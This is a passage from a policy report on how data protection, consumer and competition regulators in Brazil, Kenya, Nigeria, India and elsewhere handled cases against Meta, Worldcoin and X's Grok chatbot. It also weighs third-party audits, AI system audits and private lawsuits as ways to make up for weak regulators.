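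They have been less successful at changing what WhatsApp does. Brazil got results soonest, through recommendations, but did not get a lasting right for users to refuse data sharing. Indian users were promised more control only after the case had gone through the competition commission, the appeal tribunal and a Supreme Court hearing. Nigeria won the largest penalty but has seen the least change in WhatsApp's practices.

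### Do these authorities know enough about data?

Consumer and competition officials may understand markets and contracts better than databases, and the Brazilian interviews support this objection. One official blamed universities for not teaching digital law and said public institutions were slow to recognise illegal practices in digital markets.

The WhatsApp cases suggest that authorities can manage despite this ignorance when the breach is visible from the outside. Anyone could read the terms and see that users had no choice. The FCCPC also worked with the data protection commission, and CADE relied on the ANPD. An authority would need more skill to find out whether a lender's scoring model treats women unfairly, because the lender's terms of service would not reveal it.

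A bigger limitation of competition law is that its rules on abuse of dominance apply only to dominant companies, so the law that caught Meta would miss most of the lending apps that harassed borrowers in Kenya and Nigeria. Consumer law covers small firms too, and Nigeria has already struck lenders off the consumer authority's approved list. Neither kind of law is much use against the state, so complaints about facial recognition in Paraná's schools would still have gone to the data protection agency or the courts.

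### Does overlap cause conflict?

Brazilian officials worried that one authority might order a company to do what another had forbidden, and that a judge with less expertise would have to resolve the conflict. In the WhatsApp case, the authorities reached different conclusions but didn't impose contradictory duties.

Nigerian companies have already argued in court over which authority is in charge. The WhatsApp tribunal held that the FCCPC may regulate competition and consumer protection even in industries that have their own regulator. Earlier, in February 2025, the Federal High Court appeared to resolve a similar telecommunications dispute in the FCCPC's favour, according to *Implications for Nigeria's Communications Sector* (2025), an analysis by the law firm Templars. The Federal High Court is a court of first instance, so a higher court could still disagree.

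Overlap also protects the public when one regulator is weak or too close to industry. As one Brazilian official put it, "If one is captured, the other can act." Overlap can help even without proof of capture. In Nigeria, the data protection commission gave up its orders against Meta, but that did not cancel the FCCPC's penalty, because the FCCPC had its own legal powers and case.

The drawback is that a company faces several investigations and can complain about the total, as Meta did in Nigeria. Merging the authorities into a single digital regulator would avoid this, but it would also remove the second line of defence. The Brazilian officials mostly opposed the idea. They had an interest in keeping their powers, as noted in the study, but their preferred alternative is sensible. They wanted the authorities to have a duty to consult each other and clear procedures for sharing information,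 without an obligation to reach the same conclusion.

Such duties require few resources, but a voluntary forum for cooperation can fall out of use. The EU set up a Digital Clearinghouse in 2017 for data protection, consumer and competition authorities to exchange information, but the study found no record of meetings after 2020. Although Brazil's four bodies had formal agreements, their cooperation began because their officials already knew and trusted one another. Relying on such relationships again would be risky, given the ANPD's high staff turnover.

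## What happened when several countries faced the same product?

The dispute over WhatsApp's terms of service showed how regulators handle a document anyone can read. Three later cases involved AI or the personal data behind it. Meta wanted to train AI on people's public posts, a project called Worldcoin paid people for scans of their irises, and users of the chatbot Grok made sexualised images of real women and children. Each company offered much the same product in many countries, so comparing what it did next in each place may show how much the local regulator mattered.

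### Meta's AI training

On 22 May 2024 Meta announced on its Brazilian blog that it might use content people had shared publicly, including photos and captions, for its generative AI. Users could object, but only through a complicated series of steps, according to The Brazilian Report (2024). Meta gave people in the EU and Britain a similar notice on 4 June, and Rede Onda Digital, a Brazilian news site, reported that people there reacted badly to it.

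Brazil's ANPD ordered Meta to stop on 2 July, 41 days after the blog post. The order covered all Meta's products and extended to people who did not use them, according to a note by the law firm Campos Thomaz, *ANPD orders precautionary suspension of processing of personal data* (2024). People without an account can still appear in a friend's photo, but they have no settings page where they can object.

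The agency used a preventive measure, which requires only a risk of serious harm that would be hard to repair, not proof that Meta had broken the law. It backed the measure with a fine of R$50,000 (about 8,800 dollars) for each day of disobedience, a trivial sum for Meta. At that rate, the company would have taken 1,000 days to reach the agency's R$50 million cap for a single infraction. Openly defying a published order would probably have hurt Meta more, in court and in the press, than the fine.

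To comply, Meta had to file documents showing that its privacy policy no longer included the section on AI training, and a signed declaration that it had stopped using Brazilians' data to train AI (Campos Thomaz 2024 lists both in Portuguese). Anyone could check the policy, but the agency could not see into Meta's data centres, so it relied on the declaration as evidence that the training had stopped. A false declaration would have been risky for whoever signed it, so it was better than no evidence, but weaker than an inspection.

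Acting early made up for part of this weakness. Developers find it very hard to remove one person's posts from a model after training, so an early order, even a provisional one, protects people better than a heavy fine two years later. The order was open to review and did not settle whether Meta could later use Brazilians' posts on better terms.

India could not have copied Brazil's order because its Board did not yet exist. Kenya's ODPC could have issued an enforcement notice, but its maximum fine is less than Brazil's daily fine would total in five days. Nigeria's commission could threaten a far larger fine, but its case against Meta at the time was about advertising and data transfers.

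### Worldcoin in Kenya

Tools for Humanity, an American company co-founded by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, developed Worldcoin, now called World. A device called the Orb photographs a person's irises, and software turns the picture into a code. The project compares each new code with those it has stored to prevent anyone from registering twice, and offers the result as proof that an account belongs to a human. In Kenya, it gave each person who registered about KSh 7,000 (50 dollars) in its own cryptocurrency. *Kenya High Court's Worldcoin Determination*, published by CIPIT, a law and technology research centre in Nairobi, reports that more than 350,000 Kenyans registered within a week of the launch, a quarter of the project's users worldwide.

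The ODPC had known about the scans for over a year when crowds began queuing in mid-2023. According to the High Court of Kenya's *Republic v Tools for Humanity Corporation* (2025), it discovered them in March 2022 and spent that spring and summer writing to the company about its legal grounds and missing documents. On 23 June 2022 it told the company to restrict its use of the data until it gave a lawful basis or 60 days had passed. On 14 September the company's lawyers replied by email that their clients would carry on. The 60 days had passed by then, so the restriction had expired without the company having to give a lawful basis. The judge nevertheless called the email "utter defiance", because the company still had no lawful basis.

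The state moved much faster once the queues were in the news. On 2 August 2023 the ODPC and the Communications Authority jointly raised concerns, and that month the government suspended the project. Parliament set up a committee to investigate. The ODPC cancelled the companies' registrations on 5 September, found them liable the next day and issued an enforcement notice. The law and the ODPC's staff had changed little since 2022. The main differences were publicity and the support of other state bodies, which could do more to the company than a small regulator could alone.

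It is less clear how promptly the company obeyed. A parliamentary committee complained that the company had kept operating after the High Court ordered it to preserve the data, according to JURIST's *Office of Data Protection Commissioner finds WorldCoin violated data protection regulations* (2023). The companies said they stopped all operations in Kenya after losing their registrations, according to a ruling that Kenya Law (2024) published.

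None of this got the scans deleted. In 2024 the police dropped their investigation, and The Eastleigh Voice's *Worldcoin to resume Kenya operations after police drop investigation* reported that the project could return. The order to delete them came from a court case that five organisations, including the Katiba Institute and the Law Society of Kenya, had filed in August 2023.

The companies argued that these organisations had no right to sue, because nobody had scanned their irises, and that they should have complained to the ODPC first. Justice Roselyne Aburili rejected both arguments. Kenya's constitution lets anyone sue in the public interest, and only people whose data a company holds can complain to the ODPC, so the court could not require the organisations to go there first. The Indian judges did the opposite when they referred Parth Sharma to a Board that had no members.

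Two other objections concerned the reach of Kenyan law. The company that operated the Orbs locally argued that judicial review, in which a court examines the lawfulness of a decision, applied only to public bodies. The judge held that it also covers private companies that violate constitutional rights. The foreign companies, two of them registered in the Cayman Islands and the British Virgin Islands, complained that nobody had served them with papers abroad. She found that they had waived this objection because their Nairobi lawyers had accepted the papers and argued the case for them. A foreign company with no local lawyers or agents would probably have been harder to bring to court.

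On 5 May 2025 she ruled that the companies had violated Kenyans' right to privacy. They had not carried out a proper impact assessment, and consent that people gave in exchange for tokens was not free. Her findings relied heavily on the ODPC's evidence, including the letters that had failed to stop the company in 2022. She banned further collection on those terms and gave the companies seven days to erase the data under the ODPC's supervision. She did not impose a fine or award compensation.

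### Did anyone verify the deletion?

The deletion, due within seven days, took several months. ODPC officials travelled to Germany in November 2025 to watch it, according to Nation's *Worldcoin*, and the court told the office to announce that it had supervised the deletion. In a notice dated 20 January 2026, the ODPC confirmed that the company had deleted all the biometric data it had collected from Kenyans. The confirmation followed what Capital News' *ODPC Confirms Deletion of Kenyans' Biometric Data by Worldcoin* (2026) calls a comprehensive compliance audit. The Katiba Institute, which had reason to object if it doubted this, welcomed it as full compliance.

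Supervising a foreign company's deletion of data abroad is a considerable achievement for a regulator from a poorer country, and it provides much stronger evidence of deletion than Meta's signed declaration. But officials can watch somebody delete a database without knowing whether it was the only copy. Kenya's parliamentary committee had found that the project stored its data on Amazon's servers in South Africa, but the officials went to Germany. The visit could still have been enough if they examined the company's cloud accounts, which an engineer can manage from anywhere.

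What counts as biometric data is also open to argument. World says its technology makes the information anonymous, and it has asked for a legal ruling on this in Europe. The passage that the Kenyan press quoted from the ODPC's confirmation does not distinguish iris images from the codes that software makes from them. Publishing the audit's method would settle both doubts at almost no cost.

### Worldcoin in Brazil and Europe

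In Brazil the ANPD opened an inspection on 11 November 2024 and intervened 73 days later, on 23 January 2025. It let the scans continue but banned the company from paying people for them, in cryptocurrency or any other form, with a fine of R$50,000 for each day it disobeyed (Digital Watch's *Brazilian authorities reaffirm the World crypto ban over privacy concerns*). The agency reasoned much as the Kenyan judge had. Many of the scanning sites were in poor districts, and the agency thought payment was often the main or only reason people agreed.

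A ban on payments suits a regulator with few engineers, because anyone with the app can see whether it still offers tokens. The company stopped operating in Brazil even though the agency had not told it to stop scanning, which supports the agency's view that people came for the tokens.

The company then spent months trying to get round the ban. *Voto Nº 19/2025/DIR-AS/CD* (Sabbat, 2025), a vote by one of the agency's directors, describes what happened. The board rejected an appeal on 10 February. In March the company offered to separate the payment from the scan and to stop using consent as its legal ground, but the board refused that too, on the advice of Miola (2025) in *Voto Nº 11/2025/DIR-IM/CD*. In May the company proposed a third version, in which people in Brazil would receive nothing for their own scan but could, 24 hours later, invite friends and earn tokens for each one who registered.

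The agency's own inspectors thought this complied with the ban, because it broke the direct link between a person's scan and a payment. Sabbat disagreed, since the money would still depend on capturing somebody's irises. His argument is better, because only people who had already registered could send invitations, so they would still have needed a scan to get the payments. On 6 August 2025 the board upheld the ban, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Board of Directors of the National Data Protection Authority upheld order*.

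The board therefore ruled on this payment scheme three times in a year when the agency decided none of its sanctioning proceedings. Interim orders let the board act quickly, but a determined company can take up a lot of a regulator's time by redesigning its product and asking again.

European regulators were no quicker than Kenya's. Spain imposed a temporary ban in March 2024, seven months after Kenya's suspension, and its National Court upheld the ban (JURIST, *Spain High Court reaffirms data protection agency's decision*, 2024). When the ban expired, the company made a binding promise to stay out of Spain until the end of the year or until Bavaria's data protection authority reached a final decision (UODO, the Polish regulator, *Worldcoin zobowiązuje się do zaprzestania działalności w Hiszpanii*, 2025). Bavaria led the European investigation because the company's European headquarters is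 there.

The Bavarian authority issued its order on 19 December 2024, more than fifteen months after Kenya's office had found the companies liable, but its investigators had looked further into the system. In its decision (BayLDA, 2025), it reprimanded the Worldcoin Foundation for storing iris codes from 24 July 2023 to 14 May 2024 as plain text, which anyone who got into the database could have read. Kenyans were queuing at the Orbs in the first weeks of that period, so their codes may have been in the database. The Kenyan judgment was based on missing registrations and assessments and the lack of valid consent, all of which a court can establish from documents.

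Bavaria also ordered the Foundation to erase European users' codes, but the deadline was a week after the decision became final, and World appealed (Euronews (2024)). Kenya secured deletion by a cruder method, and may well have done so sooner. The core of the product has not changed. In October 2026 World opened its identity app to people in more than 150 countries, and its strongest form of proof still requires a scan by an Orb, according to EconoTimes' *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries*.

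### Grok's sexualised images

In early January 2026, people were using Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI built into the social network X, to make explicit images of women and children without their consent. Indonesia and Malaysia were the first countries to block it, on 10 and 11 January (Berry 2026, *Malaysia, Indonesia block Grok AI bot over explicit images*). The British media regulator, Ofcom, announced an investigation on 12 January, and California had announced one by 14 January. X then announced further restrictions, which the European Commission promised to assess carefully, as DW reported. The EU opened an investigation in late January.

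Indonesia was the first country to block the chatbot, even though it had no data protection authority. Its communications ministry could block a service without first proving a breach or calculating a fine, so the lack of a regulator did little to slow the country's response to a public scandal that any official could see on a screen. The same power would be no use against a bank's faulty scoring model, and it is dangerous in the hands of a government that dislikes what people write on X. Blocking also cuts off everyone who was using the chatbot lawfully.

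Malaysia and Indonesia both restored access to Grok in return for promises. Malaysia's communications regulator had appointed lawyers to start legal proceedings, but it lifted its block in under two weeks, after X confirmed that it had added safeguards. The regulator did not specify the safeguards, according to APSN (2026). Indonesia kept its ban for three weeks (The Jakarta Post's *Indonesia lets Grok resume, lifting ban over sexualised images* (2026)). It restored Grok on condition that the ministry could keep evaluating the service and suspend it again if it found violations (RTHK's *Indonesia to restore access to Musk's Grok chatbot* (2026)). The Philippines also restored access after X agreed to safety measures (ContentAsia's *Malaysia, Philippines, Indonesia lift Grok block* (2026)).

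The company limited image generation and editing to paying subscribers, which reduces the number of people who can make such pictures but does not change what the software will produce. X also promised to stop Grok from generating sexualised images of women and children, which addresses the harm directly. Outsiders can test this promise by entering requests and looking at the results.

Brazil did some of this testing. When complaints about Grok arrived, inspectors at the ANPD had already tested the platform repeatedly and found conduct that fell within the agency's powers. Later in 2026, two presidential decrees gave the agency a more specific legal basis by setting duties for internet platforms. It scheduled monitoring of AI-made intimate images for June and July (ANPD (2026)) and also planned to check how prepared AI providers and app stores were for the new rules. A small regulator can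 test a chatbot from the outside with an account, a careful list of requests and someone to record the answers. This works less well for a system whose results only the company sees.

### How much credit each regulator deserves

| Product and place | Who acted, and when | Power used | What the company did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta AI training, Brazil | ANPD, July 2024, 41 days after Meta's notice | Provisional ban, R$50,000 a day | Had to change its policy and certify that it had stopped |
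| World, Kenya | ODPC from 2022; wider government, August 2023; High Court, May 2025 | Suspension, cancelled registration, deletion order | Ignored the first directive; later lost access and deleted the data |
| World, Brazil | ANPD, January 2025, 73 days after opening its inspection | Ban on payment, R$50,000 a day | Stopped operating, then proposed two workarounds, which the board refused |
| World, Spain | Data protection agency, March 2024 | Temporary ban | Promised not to resume for a time |
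| World, Bavaria | Data protection authority, December 2024 | Reprimand and erasure order | Appealed |
| Grok, Indonesia | Communications ministry, 10 January 2026 | Block for three weeks | Promised safeguards |
| Grok, Malaysia | Communications regulator, 11 January 2026 | Block for under two weeks | Promised unspecified safeguards |
| Grok, Brazil | ANPD, early 2026 | Tests and monitoring | No change specific to Brazil |
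| Grok, Britain and EU | Ofcom, 12 January; European Commission, late January 2026 | Investigations | Announced curbs between the two |

The table covers only cases where somebody acted. Where no authority objected to the same product, there is no order or judgment to study, so the table cannot show how often regulators succeed. The cases also tend to come from places where the company was most active. Kenya supplied a quarter of World's users, so both the offence and the public reaction were larger there than in a country with a few hundred scans.

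The companies were also dealing with several governments at once, but where a change applied can help show which government caused it. World stopped people in Brazil from claiming tokens for a scan but still offered them elsewhere, so the ANPD's order almost certainly caused that change. The deletion of Kenyans' data and the promise to stay out of Spain are equally easy to trace. X's curbs on Grok are harder to trace because authorities in Indonesia, Malaysia, Britain and California had all moved against it within five days. Each of them may have contributed, or the bad publicity alone may have been enough. A change confined to one country doesn't help people elsewhere, so the regulators whose influence is easiest to prove may have helped the fewest people.

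Regulators also learn from one another. Data Privacy Brasil gave the ANPD's board a list of investigations of World by other authorities, including those in France, Britain, South Korea and Bavaria, and Sabbat cited it in his vote. A regulator that acts later faces a company already under pressure and can use other regulators' findings, so Brazil may have moved quickly in 2025 partly because other authorities had acted first.

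Even so, a regulator's staff size is a poor guide to how fast it acted. A ministry standing in for a missing authority blocked Grok first, and Kenya's office of about 100 people suspended World before Spain or Bavaria took formal action. Speed seems to have depended more on whether a regulator could act before proving a breach and whether the rest of the state would back it. Skill mattered more afterwards, when someone had to check what the company had done. Malaysia accepted safeguards that it did not describe, and Brazil accepted a signature from Meta. The Bavarian investigators, by contrast, had to understand how World's database worked to find that it held iris codes in plain text.

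## Can outside auditors do the work of government inspectors?

A regulator that lacks technical staff like Bavaria's can require companies to hire outside experts. In a third-party audit, an outside firm checks whether a company complies with the law and reports what it finds. The company pays for the audit, and the regulator reads the results. This arrangement is attractive to an authority with a hundred staff and several hundred thousand controllers to supervise.

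But the company normally chooses the auditor too. An auditor who reports a breach risks losing the client to a competitor who would have overlooked it, so lenient auditors tend to win the business. To measure how far this distorts the reports, someone has to repeat the audits and compare the results. Economists did this in the Indian state of Gujarat, for audits of pollution rather than personal data.

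### The Gujarat experiment

Gujarat's High Court introduced pollution audits in 1996 because government inspections seemed to be failing. A certified audit firm visits the plant three times a year, samples its waste water and smoke, and reports to the plant and the state pollution board, which supervises about 20,000 plants. To keep audits honest, the rules barred any team from auditing more than 15 plants a year and any firm from keeping a client for more than three years in a row, and they let the board strike off auditors who filed false reports. Yet plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while taking and analysing the samples at a typical textile plant cost around 40,000, so many auditors cannot have been taking all the samples.

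Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the board to change the arrangement for 233 plants, chosen at random from the 473 due for audits around Gujarat's two largest cities. The other 240 stayed under the old rules for comparison.

At the 233 plants, the researchers assigned the auditor at random and the plant had to accept. They paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Staff from engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat 20 percent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year the researchers tied pay to accuracy, as measured by these repeat readings. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

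Late in the second year, the colleges also repeated the auditors' readings at a sample of plants under the old rules. The auditors had reported that 93 percent of these plants were within the legal limit for airborne particles, most of them only just. The colleges found that 59 percent were over the limit. Across all pollutants, about 29 percent of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance.

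The new arrangement cut false reports of compliance by about 80 percent. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and they reported more honestly at the plants that did not pay them. Gujarat therefore already had competent auditors, but they had reasons to lie when the plants paid them.

The plants with the new audits then cut their pollution. About six months after the last audits, it was on average 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the other plants. For a common measure of organic waste in water, a drop of that size would be about 43 milligrams per litre, more than the legal limit of 30. The estimate falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 if the researchers cap a few extreme readings, although they give good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

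Almost all the improvement came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely changed, because moderate offenders rarely faced serious penalties even when auditors reported their pollution honestly. The board threatened closure or cut off the electricity in more than 70 percent of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 percent where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

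Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the cost at about 1,300 dollars per plant and the benefits at about 7,300. They cannot separate the effects of the four changes, though reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped. The experiment lasted only two years, and the colleges might eventually have started colluding with the auditors. Because the central fund was research money, the experiment also didn't test how companies would react to paying the regulator for an auditor they had not chosen.

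### Why extra inspections changed little

Over the same period, these economists also tested the more obvious remedy of sending government inspectors more often. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues doubled the inspection rate at a randomly chosen group of plants and assigned the extra visits at random, but compliance rose only slightly.

Duflo and colleagues' explanation is that the board was already sending its inspectors to the plants it suspected most. Half of the plants received less than one inspection a year, while those the board expected to be dirtiest might receive ten. The extra random visits therefore went mostly to plants where inspectors had less to find. They estimate that an inspection the board chose cut pollution three times as much as one assigned at random. This supports the way Kenya's data protection office concentrated its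 audits on digital lenders.

The 2018 study also found that the board had poor information about pollution, and that better monitoring would reduce emissions. Honest audits could supply that information. A regulator gets the most from combining audits and inspections if it uses audit reports to decide where to send its few inspectors, and repeats randomly chosen audits so that auditors can't predict which ones will be checked.

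### What carries over to AI

The payment reforms would apply best to AI. An auditor has the same reason to please a client whether the subject is smoke or a credit-scoring model, and a regulator needs no engineers to collect fees and assign auditors. Duflo and colleagues suggest that assignments should last longer than a year where an auditor must spend months learning a client's systems. Random assignment also needs enough audit firms to choose from. Gujarat had 42 in the first year, while many countries have hardly anyone who can audit an AI system.

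Back-checks are harder to transfer to AI. Pollution has a legal limit and is measured with a standard instrument, so two teams that sample the same chimney within days should get similar numbers. The law may set no limit on how much a credit-scoring model's error rates can differ between men and women. The result also depends on which applicants the auditor samples and what counts as an error, and the lender may update the model between visits.

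A regulator can remove part of this difficulty by specifying the test in advance and requiring the company to keep the records and the version of the model that the auditor used. A second team could then repeat the calculation and should get the same answer. This works for an error rate but not for a judgement, such as whether people gave their consent freely. Paying auditors bonuses for accuracy has the same limit, because the regulator needs a reliable answer to check theirs against.

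### Nigeria's licensed auditors

Nigeria's national audit scheme for data protection is built around the arrangement that failed in Gujarat. The law lets the Nigeria Data Protection Commission (NDPC) license private firms, called Data Protection Compliance Organisations, to audit companies and report on them. According to THISDAY, an official told the firms in November 2026 that the commission had too few people and too little money to supervise data controllers by itself. The number of licensed firms has grown from 17 to 367. *Requirement*, an older NDPC page, says consultancies, IT providers, audit firms and law firms may all qualify.

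A company hires one of these firms to carry out its yearly audit and file the result, called a compliance audit return, which only a licensed firm can file. The audit covers governance, security, risk assessment, data transfers abroad and outside processors, and the company pays a filing fee, plus a surcharge of up to 50 percent if the return is late (Mondaq's *Data Protection Compliance in Nigeria*). A newer template also covers AI governance and requires evidence as well as written policies, according to Advocaat Law Practice's *What You Should Know About the New Data Protection Compliance Audit Regime*.

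The commission issues an "audit trust mark" as proof of compliance after a successful filing, according to TEMPLARS's *Data Protection Compliance in Nigeria* (2025). Customers may reasonably take the mark to mean that the company handles data well, when it may mean only that the company filed a return.

The licensed firms also sell advice. NDPC's *DPCO Registration & Requirements* says that the licence covers training, auditing and consulting. Two Nigerian lawyers, Alex-Adedipe and Atanda, write that the firms also provide data protection officers. So one firm could design a company's privacy programme, supply the officer who runs it and then audit the result. Olatunji, the commission's head, has encouraged the advisory work, telling the firms in November that they had new consulting opportunities because the government had ordered ministries to obey the data protection law.

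Licence renewal also rewards firms for filing more audit reports. According to TheNigeriaLawyer, firms applying for renewal must state how many they have filed. A firm that loses clients because it warns them of bad findings will have fewer reports to declare.

The commission received 622 audit reports in its first year and later more than 3,000 a year, according to Leadership's *Data Protection Commission Invokes 19 DPCO Licences, Increases Fees to N2m*. Vanguard gives a running total of 8,155 returns, against 38,677 registered controllers and processors of "major importance". Even if each return came from a different registered organisation, only about a fifth of those registered would have filed one. These figures also suggest that registrations make up most of the 41,000 filings and registrations that Olatunji announced in October 2026.

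The evidence on audit quality is thin and mostly discouraging. A trainer at the commission's November course told reporters that compliance audits had "a lot of gaps", because auditors did not understand the work deeply enough or made procedural mistakes. One participant admitted that her profession had been doing many things badly. The commission threatens to revoke the licences of firms that file false reports, and in one year it revoked 19 of about 300. It also raised the licence fee from 50,000 naira to 2 million to keep out firms that were not serious. But nobody appears to have repeated a sample of Nigerian audits, so their error rate can't be compared with Gujarat's.

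Repeating some of the audits would be an efficient use of a small staff. The 300 firms file about 3,000 returns a year, an average of ten each. If the commission repeated a random 5 percent of the audits, it would do 150 a year, and the average firm would have a 40 percent chance of having at least one of its audits repeated. That risk should worry firms, because a firm that lost its licence would lose all its clients. If the commission instead used the 150 visits to inspect the country's 500,000 or so controllers directly, each controller would have a 0.03 percent chance of inspection.

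The commission could also move towards central payment without building a new system. Companies already pay it a filing fee, so it could collect the audit fee at the same time and assign the auditor itself. The audit firms would presumably object, especially the largest, which have the most clients to lose.

### India's audit duty

India's data protection law requires audits only of the large controllers it calls "significant data fiduciaries". Each must appoint an independent data auditor, and the 2025 Rules require an audit and an impact assessment every twelve months. Whoever carries them out must send the significant findings to the Data Protection Board. Limiting the duty to large companies is sensible because skilled auditors are scarce and these companies hold the most data.

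The October 2026 order that clarified these duties was a "removal of difficulties" order, as India Briefing notes. Such orders can fill gaps in the Act but cannot contradict it. The Act requires the company to appoint an auditor, so the order cannot take that choice away.

India may also repeat Gujarat's mistake of neglecting audit reports. The state's pollution board hardly examined the reports it received because it assumed they were false, and factory owners once sued unsuccessfully to abolish the audits, arguing that nobody followed them up. India's Data Protection Board still had no members in mid-November 2026, so it had nobody to read such reports. Even a full Board would probably need a complaint, a breach report or a referral before it could check a dishonest auditor's clean report.

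### Audits of AI systems

Most Nigerian audits examine a company's policies and records, but an audit of an AI system also has to establish whether the system works, and for whom. *Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026) counted fewer than twenty published audits and assessments of AI systems across Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, and South and Southeast Asia in ten years, although researchers have documented 234 algorithms in Latin America's public sector alone. The paper comes from the Eticas Foundation, whose commercial arm sells AI audits, so the foundation has an interest in concluding that more are needed. The paper's cases are still the best available evidence of what such audits find.

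In 2019 and 2020, Eticas audited a system that scores 3.9 million children for their risk of harm in a Latin American country, which the paper does not name. The developers had trained it to predict which children would enter a programme that separates them from their families, because that was the outcome it could predict best. Many abused or neglected children never enter such a programme, sometimes because their cases never reach the authorities, so the system was likely to miss children whom the state had already overlooked.

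Its advertised performance was also misleading. The developers reported a score of 0.94 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. That score measures how well the system ranks children overall, which is easier when very few of them have the outcome. Only about 3 children in 1,000 entered the separation programme. The system raised an alert for the 5 percent of children it rated most at risk, and this group included 73 percent of those who were later separated. In a group of 1,000 children, it would flag 50 and catch about two of the three. Some of the other 48 may have needed help, but a caseworker who thought the system was "94 percent accurate" would greatly overestimate what an alert meant, and would be wrong to relax when there was none.

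The auditors found that the system also scored 16- and 17-year-olds, although its developers had left them out of the training data. It gave Indigenous children higher scores even though its developers had excluded Indigenous status from the model. Eticas delivered its report in March 2020. The institutions that commissioned the report never published it, and the authors do not know whether anyone acted on it.

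Eticas's published audit of Robot Laura, a Brazilian system that warns hospital staff when a patient may be deteriorating, found that the system's predictions that a patient would die in hospital were right 68 percent of the time for men aged 18 to 39, but only 39 percent for women of the same age. The system also missed a disproportionate share of the younger women who were in danger. Eticas recommended warning staff about this and recalibrating the system. But the developer supplied the 2,874 records the auditors used, all from one hospital, and could have influenced the result by choosing which ones to include. A regulator that can compel a company to hand over data could reduce that risk by selecting the sample itself.

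Eticas also worked with the German agency GIZ on lighter assessments of thirteen systems in Africa, Asia and the Pacific, including a landslide warning system in Rwanda and a tool that estimates coffee yields in Uganda. Many of the problems were easy to fix because most of the systems were at an early stage. In Uganda, for example, the assessors recommended balancing the number of men and women in the training data and removing farmers' identities before releasing the data. The teams cooperated willingly, but those that followed the advice received no certificate, contract or funding for doing so.

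### Should auditors test the model or its effects?

Galdon Clavell and Magaard draw five lessons from these cases, and the first is to evaluate impacts instead of models. They want auditors to use outcome data and evidence from affected communities to examine what happens to the people a system scores or advises. They also call the AI "black box" largely a myth. Evaluating impacts suits countries with few specialists, because an auditor can compare decisions with outcomes without access to a foreign company's code.

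Outcome data can show auditors that a system is failing but may not show them why. In the child welfare audit, Eticas found the missing age groups and the misleading choice of target because it had confidential access to the data and to the history of the model's development. Outcome data alone would probably have revealed the missed children but not the reasons. Amnesty International, working without access, could not complete an audit of a welfare system in the Indian state of Telangana, and published its method and human rights findings instead. Auditors should start with effects, but the law should let them examine the system when the effects look bad.

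The second lesson is that rules can measure the wrong things. New York City requires employers who use hiring algorithms to publish a yearly bias audit based on overall selection rates for different groups. Fewer than 5 percent of the employers covered published one, and those that did reported acceptable results. A system can pass this kind of test and still treat one group badly at a particular stage of hiring. Most organisations in Nigeria have not filed either, so finding the companies that ignore a template matters more than making it detailed.

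The next two lessons deal with problems that an auditor can describe but not solve. A system's builders, hosts and users may be in different countries, and each can say that somebody else is responsible. The paper proposes that governments write audit duties into procurement contracts, which a ministry can do without waiting for a new law. It also warns that a correct prediction is useless if the state cannot act on it, as when there is no one to take a landslide alert to the village.

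The last lesson is to publish the results. The child welfare audit and the hospital audit both found serious faults, but only the hospital audit gave patients, journalists or other governments findings they could use. Publication costs a regulator almost nothing and lets outsiders notice audits that look too good.

The paper mainly argues that lower-income countries lack audits because nobody pays for them, and that expertise grows once somebody does. Nigeria's experience partly supports this. Hundreds of firms appeared when the state created demand for audits, though the trainer's remarks suggest that skill grew more slowly than the number of firms. The paper proposes that development banks and charities fund AI projects only if the contract requires an independent evaluation and guarantees its publication. This could work faster than legislation. But a bank that has financed a system, like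 a factory owner, has a reason to prefer a favorable audit. The institutions behind the child welfare system kept its audit secret, so a funder should not choose the auditor alone.

### What a regulator must keep for itself

Auditors have no reason to pursue a company that never hired one, so the regulator has to know who owes an audit and chase those who do not file. Each year, about 30 percent of the plants in the Gujarat experiment submitted no report, and Duflo and colleagues found signs that especially dirty plants were among them. Even a very small office can check a list of licensed banks or lenders against a list of audit returns.

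The regulator should also control who audits whom. If it cannot assign auditors and pay them centrally, it can at least forbid audit firms from auditing clients they have advised. This rule costs almost nothing, though enforcing it means asking audit firms to declare their other contracts with each client.

Back-checks need only a small technical staff. If two people spent a week on each one, 150 a year would occupy about seven full-time employees. Universities could supply some of them, as engineering colleges did in Gujarat, where they did not compete for the same audits. For AI systems, the regulator would also need the right to obtain the model version, the test data and the auditor's calculations, since it cannot repeat an audit from the auditor's conclusions alone.

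The regulator also has to keep the power to punish. In the year before the experiment began, Gujarat's board had cut off utilities to about a tenth of the plants in the study, so the dirtiest plants had good reason to clean up once auditors reported honestly. An honest audit would give a large Kenyan bank much less reason to change, because Kenya's cap on fines is low.

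## Can private claims make up for a weak regulator?

Kenya's data protection office cannot fine a bank more than KSh 5 million, but that cap does not limit the compensation the bank may owe its customers. If the bank harmed 10,000 people and owed each KSh 10,000, it would have to pay KSh 100 million. In private enforcement, individuals, associations or public prosecutors sue companies for compensation or a court order. This approach appeals to countries with weak regulators because the victims and their lawyers do much of the work.

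Victims often know things an inspector would struggle to find out, such as which account details a fraudster quoted on the phone. Their claims take nothing from the regulator's budget, and they can still sue if a minister leaves the regulator's posts empty. Taxpayers still pay for the courts, but the courts already exist and are usually more independent than a new authority.

Most victims have little reason to sue. A lawsuit is worthwhile only if the chance of winning, multiplied by the likely award, exceeds the cost of bringing it. A leak that causes each of a million customers R$20 of harm does R$20 million of damage, but few of them would hire a lawyer over R$20. Proof is also difficult because the company holds the records that would show what went wrong.

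Some kinds of lawsuit reduce these obstacles. In an individual action, one person sues over their own loss. In a representative action, an association or public body sues on behalf of people who have not gone to court themselves. A collective action deals with many similar claims, or with harm to a whole group, in a single case. One lawsuit can be both representative and collective, as Brazil's public civil actions usually are. Representative and collective actions spread the cost of lawyers and experts, but somebody still has to bring them.

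### Brazil's court record

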